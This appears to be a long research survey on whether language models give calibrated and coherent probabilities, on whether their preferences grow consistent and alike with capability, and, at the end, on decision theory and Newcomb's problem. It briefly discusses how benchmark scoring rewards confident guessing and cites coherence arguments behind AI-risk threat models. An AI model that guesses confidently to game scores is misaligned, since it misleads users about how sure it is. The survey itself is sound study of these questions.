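A language model can express 70 per cent confidence by giving the token "B" a probability of 0.7 on a multiple-choice question, or by writing "I am 70 per cent sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either kind of confidence can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that users normally see only the written text.

Token probabilities are harder to use when the answer is a sentence, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of one answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore asked each question many times and grouped the answers by meaning. If seven answers in ten mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70 per cent.

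### What post-training does to calibration

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. This suggested that calibration would improve with scale. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made the model's calibration worse.

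Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for both findings. Suppose a base model is 70 per cent confident on a certain kind of question but right only 60 per cent of the time. It could lower its prediction loss by moving a little probability away from its most likely answers to such questions. They argue that training on text produces improvements like this when they are easy to learn. To make this one, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give a particular answer. That is feasible for a short answer, but much harder when the answer comes after a long chain of reasoning.

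They proved parts of this argument and tested its predictions on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated either. The well-calibrated models included very small ones, so this kind of calibration seems to come from the training objective more than from capability.

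Post-training usually has a different objective. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.3 marks on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so training toward such scores rewards confident guesses.

Developers can avoid this damage by also rewarding calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's own token-level confidence as the reward. The method improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

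For models that reason before answering, it also matters whether confidence is measured before or after the reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the first as confidence that the model can solve the question, and the second as confidence that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 60 per cent. Afterwards, it should ideally be nearly 100 per cent on the six successful attempts and nearly zero on the other four.

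It is hard to say whether the newest models are better calibrated than their predecessors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting benchmarks provide some of the missing evidence. In 2025 Lukas Nel tested frontier models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than a forecaster who knew only how often such events happen.

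More recent models do better when they can search for information. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026 and search tools that returned only material published before that date. On the 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market price, and the best three were slightly more accurate. Without search, every model was less accurate than the market price.

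A model's gain from searching was more strongly correlated with the number of pages it read per question (rank correlation 0.83) than with its accuracy without tools (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained little. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. These results are good evidence that current models can forecast well, but accuracy can improve without calibration improving.

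Nobody can measure calibration until the outcomes are known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether good calibration on short, well-defined questions would extend to vague questions about the distant future. Coherence is easier to check on those vague questions because the check requires only the forecasts.

### Incoherent in the same way

Early tests found that models were incoherent in much the same way as people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

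P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

This sum tended to be above zero, as it is for people. One explanation is that answers drift toward 50 per cent. Suppose a model's coherent answers for the three events would be 30, 20 and 50 per cent, but it moves each answer a fifth of the way toward 50. It then states 34, 26 and 50 per cent, and the sum is 0.10. Zhu and Griffiths attribute the drift to a prior that the model combines with its other information, though they note that answering 50 per cent for everything would produce a similar pattern.

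The larger model in each family was less incoherent. All four models deviated in the same direction, so their errors had converged to some extent.

### A bookie against fifteen models

Daniel Paleka and colleagues developed consistency checks for forecasters, whose violations let a bookie profit. They found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar searched for the best possible Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts, instead of checking selected rules.

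They chose 100 stock-days, each pairing a stock with a date between August and December 2025. A model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and forecast the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Combining these ranges gives 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model forecast each event in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers.

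Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the bookie's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. The bookie's guaranteed profit is

max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner part is the bookie's worst-case profit, and the limit on the stakes keeps it finite. This is a *linear program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly and quickly.

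In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. A bookie can buy a third of a $1 ticket on each narrow range from the model for 26.1 cents in total, and sell it a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.2 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the payout on one of the narrow ranges covers exactly what the bookie owes on the wide one. If it falls outside, no ticket pays, so the bookie makes 1.1 cents either way.

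Across 15 models, the mean profit from betting against a model's inconsistent probabilities ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A model that gave 70 per cent to both an event and its negation would lose 20 cents. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

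At least two things limit what that correlation shows. First, the next day's return is very hard to predict, which leaves little room for any model to be much more accurate than the others. Second, incoherence directly lowers accuracy. Missing the true probability by 0.2 adds 0.04 to a forecast's expected Brier score, twice the difference between the best and worst models. Incoherence alone could therefore account for much of the correlation.

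The results also don't support a simple link between coherence and general capability. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than much newer and more capable models, including Claude Fable 5. Its coherence here was not a complete surprise, because Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for their detailed experiments after it looked especially coherent in early trials on other data.

### One sentence in the prompt

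Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding notes that should not affect the forecasts, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the model's forecasts less coherent. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70 per cent. These could raise the bookie's profit about tenfold. Even then, the profit would be only about a tenth of that against Mistral Small 3.2 without such a note, so a bad prompt did not erase the difference between the best and worst models.

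Adding a relevant news headline made the forecasts less coherent, as did instructing the model to start by counting past returns in each range. But giving the model those counts directly made the forecasts more coherent.

Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B could therefore produce coherent forecasts when given the related questions together, but did not do so when given only one. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

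More demanding questions, by contrast, increased the profit. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks moving together, the profit rose by another 0.24 cents, more than the original 0.2 cents. For questions about returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents.

Models trained specifically to give probabilities may be less sensitive to irrelevant details. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), adding an irrelevant sentence or removing a distracting paragraph changed such models' probabilities by less than 0.015 on average, while removing real evidence lowered them by 0.29 to 0.61. Larger versions were also more consistent across related questions.

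### Harder tests of coherence

Today's leading models pass many simple checks, such as giving probabilities that sum to 1. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested something harder. For example, a newspaper reports that a factory will not close, and the model must judge from past reports whether the paper is careful or careless. In separate sessions, it estimates the chance that the factory will close, the chance that the paper is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. These should satisfy

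P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless).

The correct values in this example satisfy 0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374. Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The lean is the average signed gap on a subset of questions that Potash asked in three wordings. It is positive if the direct answers were too high given the model's other estimates.

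| Model | Average size of gap | Lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. The difference between Opus and the smaller Haiku suggests that capability helps. Longer reasoning did not help. When Potash compared wordings of the same question, the wording that drew more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

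Some of the gap came from differences in wording, which averaging can reduce. For four of the seven models, part of it persisted in every wording, though this part was small for GPT-6.1 Sol. The persistent errors mostly varied from question to question, and any overall bias went in opposite directions in different models. Potash infers that these errors come from each model's own training rather than a shared tendency. Zhu and Griffiths, by contrast, found a common bias, so models may have become more coherent without sharing the same remaining errors. But the samples are small and the tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

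Even a good forecaster can give inconsistent probabilities. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The forecaster often broke elementary rules, such as the rule that a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5 per cent of the vote than by at least 1 per cent. They trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and revise the answers together. This reduced the violations by 82 to 90 per cent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent.

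The methods they compared it with show how easily coherence, calibration and accuracy come apart:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Revise using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
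| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% |

Lower values are better in both columns. The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Platt scaling, a standard calibration method that adjusts every probability with the same fitted curve, made them less consistent and slightly less accurate.

Larger models can be less consistent in their token probabilities. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested base models with up to 14 billion parameters. If a model accepts "dog" as a way to finish "A golden retriever is a", it should also accept "mammal". The share of such examples on which the model did better than chance fell from 80 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45 per cent in the largest tested. It also fell with size in the Llama and Qwen families.

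Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. "Dog" is the more natural word in that sentence, and a better predictor of text may assign it a higher probability. They adjusted the probabilities to allow for several plausible words, but this may not remove the effect entirely. The result is better evidence about token probabilities than about how a large model would answer if asked whether a golden retriever is a mammal.

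Even the best models are far from fully consistent on philosophical and other conceptual questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark called ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences fit together across separate sessions. One constraint, for example, is that A must be at least as likely as A and B together. ACCoRD has nearly 14,000 constraints, of which the index uses 567 that the researchers checked themselves. The best models score well below 100, the score for perfect consistency. The overall index, a fifth of which comes from ACCoRD, has risen roughly linearly since late 2024, but the researchers are very uncertain when models will approach the maximum on ACCoRD.

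Together, these studies suggest that more capable models tend to state more coherent probabilities. The tendency is uneven, and specific training or a better prompt can matter more than a newer model.

### Calibrated, coherent and still different

Coherent forecasters can hold opposite beliefs, and calibrated ones can also disagree. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. One forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain when the wind is from the west and 20 per cent otherwise. Another gives 80 per cent when the barometer is falling and 20 per cent otherwise. Each sign appears on 50 days, and it rains on 40 of those days and 10 of the others, so both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Both are also coherent if they assign the remaining probability to no rain. If the signs appear together on 30 days, then just one sign is present on 40 days, and on those days the forecasters disagree by 60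 percentage points.

The two forecasters would agree if each used both signs. If it rains on all 30 days with both signs, on half of the 40 days with only one, and never otherwise, each should put the chance of rain at 100, 50 and 0 per cent respectively. Their forecasts would also be more accurate. Forecasters agree when they use the same evidence well, but calibration alone does not ensure that they do so.

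Current forecasting agents can easily disagree in this way. They choose what to search for and how much to read, so two agents can answer the same question from different evidence. Even the best agent that Wang and colleagues tested had a squared error only about 31 per cent lower than that of a constant 50 per cent forecast. A single model's forecasts can also be inconsistent. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave different probabilities for the same stock after reading about a user's phone battery.

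## Do preferences become more consistent and more alike with scale?

A model that changes its forecast after reading an irrelevant fact about a phone battery has inconsistent beliefs. Agents can also have inconsistent preferences, and an old argument holds that capable agents will avoid these because they leave the agent worse off. If the argument is right, every capable agent will choose as if it were maximising a utility function. Different agents may have different functions, so models could become more consistent without becoming more alike.

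### Four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences are consistent with maximising expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities.

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes soup at least as much as salad, and salad at least as much as pasta, likes soup at least as much as pasta.
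- *Independence*: an agent that prefers soup to salad also prefers a coin toss between soup and pasta to a coin toss between salad and pasta.
- *Continuity*: suppose an agent prefers soup to salad and salad to food poisoning. It will give up the salad for soup with a small enough risk of food poisoning, but not for soup with a large enough one.

An agent that satisfies all four values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

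U(L) = Σ p(o)u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

If an agent assigns soup a utility of 10, salad 6 and pasta 0, a coin toss between soup and pasta has an expected utility of 5, so the agent chooses salad over the coin toss. Another agent could assign pasta 10 and soup 0 and satisfy the axioms equally well.

### Thirty cents for the same salad

A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup violates transitivity. Suppose the diner has a salad and will pay 10 cents to swap any dish for a preferred one. The diner pays 10 cents to swap the salad for soup, another 10 cents to swap the soup for pasta, and another 10 cents to swap the pasta for the original salad. The diner now has the same salad and 30 cents less, and would lose another 30 cents by repeating the trades.

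This is a *money pump*, which is to preferences what a Dutch book is to beliefs. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses a strict version, in which the agent knows in advance which choices it will face and still pays for something it could have kept for free. An agent that loses money only because it didn't expect an offer may have nothing wrong with its preferences.

In 2007 Steve Omohundro, writing about self-improving AI, argued that an agent can avoid losing resources for nothing only if it maximises expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that a family of "coherence theorems" supports the same conclusion. Elliott Thornley (2023) sets out the reasoning in *There are no coherence theorems*. On this reasoning, an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent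 cares about and better in none. Sufficiently advanced agents will not do this, so they will look like expected-utility maximisers.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects that none of the theorems people cite supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch-book theorems are about sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

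Completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts most. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It violates completeness because the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

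There is a money pump for gaps too. An agent that holds the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, since it prefers neither option to the other. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that such an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against a preference.

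One reply is that an agent with this policy will behave as if its preferences were complete. After the first swap, it acts as though the album were worth at least as much as the egg and the dollar. This seems right for a single series of trades, but the apparent ranking depends on which offers came first, so two copies of the agent with identical preferences could behave as if they had different utility functions.

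Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. If an agent can always name a price for swapping one world for another, and no series of swaps can take its money for nothing, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley answered that transitivity requires more than having no cycles. Someone who prefers soup to salad and salad to pasta, but does not rank soup against pasta, violates transitivity without having a cycle. A waiter could still profit if this diner swapped soup for pasta and then paid to trade back up to soup by way of salad, but the diner's preferences don't require the first swap. In the end, Shah and Thornley agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or just left the assumption of completeness unstated. Without that assumption, the argument does not show that capable agents must come to rank everything.

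### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah had earlier made a different objection, that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. A robot that drives in circles all day is a perfect maximiser if the history in which it does exactly that has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that the same method works for any history of behaviour. Even the diner may have wanted to spend the evening paying for swaps. An agent can therefore be coherent without being *goal-directed*, which means consistently acting to bring about certain outcomes.

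*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound but says it misses an important link between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still describe a pressure toward goal-directedness, even if they don't prove that agents will become goal-directed. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes to some extent, because contradictions in its preferences make it worse at getting the outcomes it wants.

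One can also restrict what the utility function may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world without chance, in which values attach only to the state at a final time. Behaviour can contradict such values. For example, a robot might be able to finish each day in either the kitchen or the loading dock. If it goes out of its way to reach the dock on Monday and the kitchen on Tuesday, no fixed strict ranking of the two places explains both choices.

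The way people train models gives a good reason to expect them to be goal-directed, and so to expect this restriction to hold. Developers often reward models for results, such as a program that passes its tests, and a model that went in circles would score badly. Shah restated in his discussion with Thornley that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI will be goal-directed, and that plausible ones exist. Experiments are still needed to test whether real models have consistent preferences over outcomes.

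### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each model had to choose which of two outcomes it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model with no clear preference will often choose the same letter every time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones to ask about.

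They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome x has a utility that varies around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ², and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a kayak has mean 1, a horse has mean 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the closer the model is to having a single ranking.

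The fit improved steadily with capability, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. More capable models also chose more decisively. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, fell below 1 per cent. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible preference patterns are cycles.

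Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models valued a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, and found that more capable models came closer to doing so. This was also true when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as when they compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

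These substantial regularities held up under changes of wording, language and context in the two models the researchers checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But the study treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences. The researchers record a model that always answers "A" as indifferent because this makes the utility function fit better. Testing for a gap would require making one option slightly better and asking again.

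### Ladders with seven steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did something close to this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder that ran, for example, from a leaky kayak to a superb one. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. Models compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

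If a model prefers a decent kayak to a horse, it should also prefer a good kayak to the horse. So the share of times it chooses the kayak should never fall as the kayak improves. Each model compares 100 ladders, each made up of one item at seven levels of quality, with 30 alternatives, which gives 3,000 series of seven shares. Its score is the percentage of series that never fall.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
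|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Consistency did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which does not reason before answering, scored 60.0, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning made more difference than size, since the smallest model with reasoning easily outscored the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that training a small model on a larger one's outputs may make the small model's values more coherent, but they did not test this.

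Reasoning helped Opus and Nemotron much less, and GLM did worse with it. The reasoning versions also received a different prompt, which told them to think the question through, so the comparison changes both the reasoning and the prompt.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time. Some of the failures are therefore real cycles. For example, a model might prefer a good kayak to a decent one, the decent one to a horse, and the horse to the good kayak. A trader could money-pump such a model, as the waiter did the diner.

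The score is crude, though. A single changed answer in 20 can make a series fail, while a model that always chose the fixed alternative would get 100, because a share that stays at zero never falls. This may have raised Opus 4.6's score, since its average choices hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top. Opus 4.6 had also written the ladders. The lowest score, 10.1 for a version of GLM-4.5 without post-training, came from the probabilities the model gave to each answer instead of counts of its answers, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

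### Why both results can be right

The two studies examined utility gaps of very different sizes. Suppose outcomes have utilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a model misjudges each by a point or so. Two outcomes picked at random are about 33 points apart on average, so the errors rarely change which one the model prefers, and cycles are rare. Neighbouring steps on a ladder may be only one point apart, so the same errors can easily reverse their order.

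To pass the ladder test, a model must also get six steps in a row right. If each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of a dip, a model will pass 74 per cent of the time, which is about what GPT-5.4 Mini scored with reasoning. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4's score of 58.6 per cent would mean dips at about 9 per cent of steps, so both models usually respond correctly to an improvement. Ajayi and colleagues found the same with a more lenient measure. The best-fitting series that never fell explained, on average, 93 per cent of the variation in the models' choices.

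Many dips are not cycles either. If a model chooses a decent kayak over a horse 90 per cent of the time and a good kayak over the horse 80 per cent of the time, it fails the ladder test but still prefers both kayaks to the horse. A cycle requires the share choosing the kayak to cross 50 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues report that most choices were decisive, which suggests a fair number of dips crossed it. Some of these could come from preferential gaps, since an agent without a settled preference between kayaks and horses may choose arbitrarily each time.

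The studies also covered different ranges of capability. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, while most of the models in the ladder study were newer and much more capable. Consistency could rise steeply with capability among weak models but depend on other factors among strong ones. The ladder study has only one family with three sizes, which is too few to rule out a general trend with size.

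### Moral dilemmas and shopping baskets

Models are also mostly but not fully consistent in tests of other kinds of choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of dilemmas that varied in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles could explain a model's majority choices in 36 of the 60 cases. The model followed its ranking at least nine times in ten in only eight of those cases. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

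*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. According to Andrews's summary in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), violations were widespread but considerably less common in models that used more tokens for reasoning. This agrees with the GPT-5.4 results and makes it more likely that reasoning helps in general, although GLM is an exception.

Andrews, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes checks that cover everything utility maximisation implies for a given set of choices. One check gives a model a budget and a list of prices. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a model with $10 buys two apples and four loaves. Later, apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its two purchases reveal opposite preferences. Sydney Afriat proved in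 1967 that some utility function explains a set of purchases exactly when they contain no contradiction of this kind, either directly or through a chain of purchases.

A standard index measures how much the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The model above would score 0.8 out of 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 in a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and colleagues. That study used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which gave the model fewer chances to contradict itself than a larger test would have. Andrews found no study that ran the corresponding test for choices under uncertainty, which checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function together explain all of a model's choices.

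Andrews considers it contested how strongly coherent values emerge in larger models. The evidence supports the claim that capable models are generally more consistent than weak ones when the options differ a lot. It does not show that further increases in size will remove the remaining contradictions. How a model reasons and how it was trained may matter more than its size.

### Do models come to prefer the same outcomes?

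Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, including models from different families. Greater consistency alone doesn't require this, since models can satisfy the axioms with different utility functions. The researchers represented each model's utilities for the 500 outcomes as a vector and compared every pair of models. They also found that, among models with similar MMLU scores, utilities varied less when the scores were higher. They call this trend *utility convergence*.

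They suspect that shared training data make the models' preferences more alike. Developers train large models on overlapping collections of text, and if models can learn similar descriptions of the world from this text, they may also learn similar evaluations of it. But the study did not vary the training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

Their other results suggest that post-training matters too. When they asked one Llama model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same network, with the same training data, gave all these answers, so a model's preferences depend heavily on the character it adopts. Developers use post-training to give a model the character of a helpful assistant, and the models in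 the study were all chat models that had been through it.

Developers can also change a model's preferences fairly easily. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. If companies trained their models toward different assemblies, the models' utilities could diverge even if their original training data were the same.

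Some of the convergence may also follow from the rise in consistency. Suppose two models share the same underlying ranking, but random variation accounts for half the variance in each one's fitted utilities. The correlation between their utilities will then be only 0.5. If random variation falls to a tenth of the variance, the correlation rises to 0.9, even though the underlying ranking hasn't changed. Many of the outcomes also have an obvious order. Almost anyone would prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike, for example. Models can become more alike on such comparisons just by understanding them better, in the same way that they agree more on factual questions as they become more accurate. A more informative test would measure convergence only on outcomes that people rank differently, and would correct for each model's inconsistency.

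The ladder study does not count against utility convergence, because it did not compare utilities between models.

### Gambles split the models in two

Choices under risk are a separate test of similarity. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between gambles. They varied the order of the options and whether the gambles involved gains or losses. They either stated the probabilities or showed only a list of 20 or 100 past results. They compared the models' and people's choices with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

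The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made similar choices, as did the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower between the groups. Both groups included models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

| | Correlation with the payoff maximiser |
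|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.86 to 1 |
| Conversational models | Below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

Reasoning models were also more consistent. The order of the options and their framing as gains or losses barely affected these models but strongly affected conversational models. People were less sensitive to framing than conversational models. Neither group of models chose much like people, and even the closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with them.

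Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that the difference comes from training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while a version of the same size trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. A similar split appeared in the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families. Size also had some effect, since larger open models were generally closer than smaller ones to both people and the payoff maximiser. But nearly all the open reasoning models moved well away from maximising the payoff when they were given past results instead of stated probabilities.

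Reasoning models agree with one another more than coherence requires. Suppose an agent must choose between $60 for certain and a 70 per cent chance of $100, which has an expected payoff of $70. If its utility is the square root of its winnings, it values the certain $60 at about 7.7 and the gamble at 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it takes the $60. This agent is risk-averse, but it satisfies all four axioms. Reasoning models could therefore have become coherent with various attitudes to risk, yet they mostly acted as if each extra dollar were worth the same. Perhaps mathematical training teaches them to treat a gamble as a problem whose correct answer is the larger expected value.

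The experiment used only three pairs of gambles, which resembled classic problems on which people depart from expected value. This probably explains why people's choices differed so much from the payoff maximiser's, and the groups might differ less on ordinary decisions. If companies now give most new models mathematical training, those models' choices on simple gambles should become more alike. There is no obvious reason why the same training would make them agree on whether a kayak is better than a horse. The evidence that preferences of that kind converge comes mainly from chat models released by early 2025.

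## Which decision theory do capable models favour, and why?

Reasoning models make similar choices between simple gambles, where the odds don't depend on who is choosing. Decision theories disagree when an agent's choice is evidence about something the agent can't influence, such as a prediction that has already been made or what a copy of the agent will do.

### A prediction already made

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player faces two boxes. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in box B only if it expected the player to take box B alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

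*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for. An agent that follows EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

It therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. Its choice can't change what is already in box B. If it thinks box B is full with probability q, taking only box B has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both.

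One-boxers point out that they usually leave with a million dollars. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a friend who could see inside the boxes would always advise taking both.

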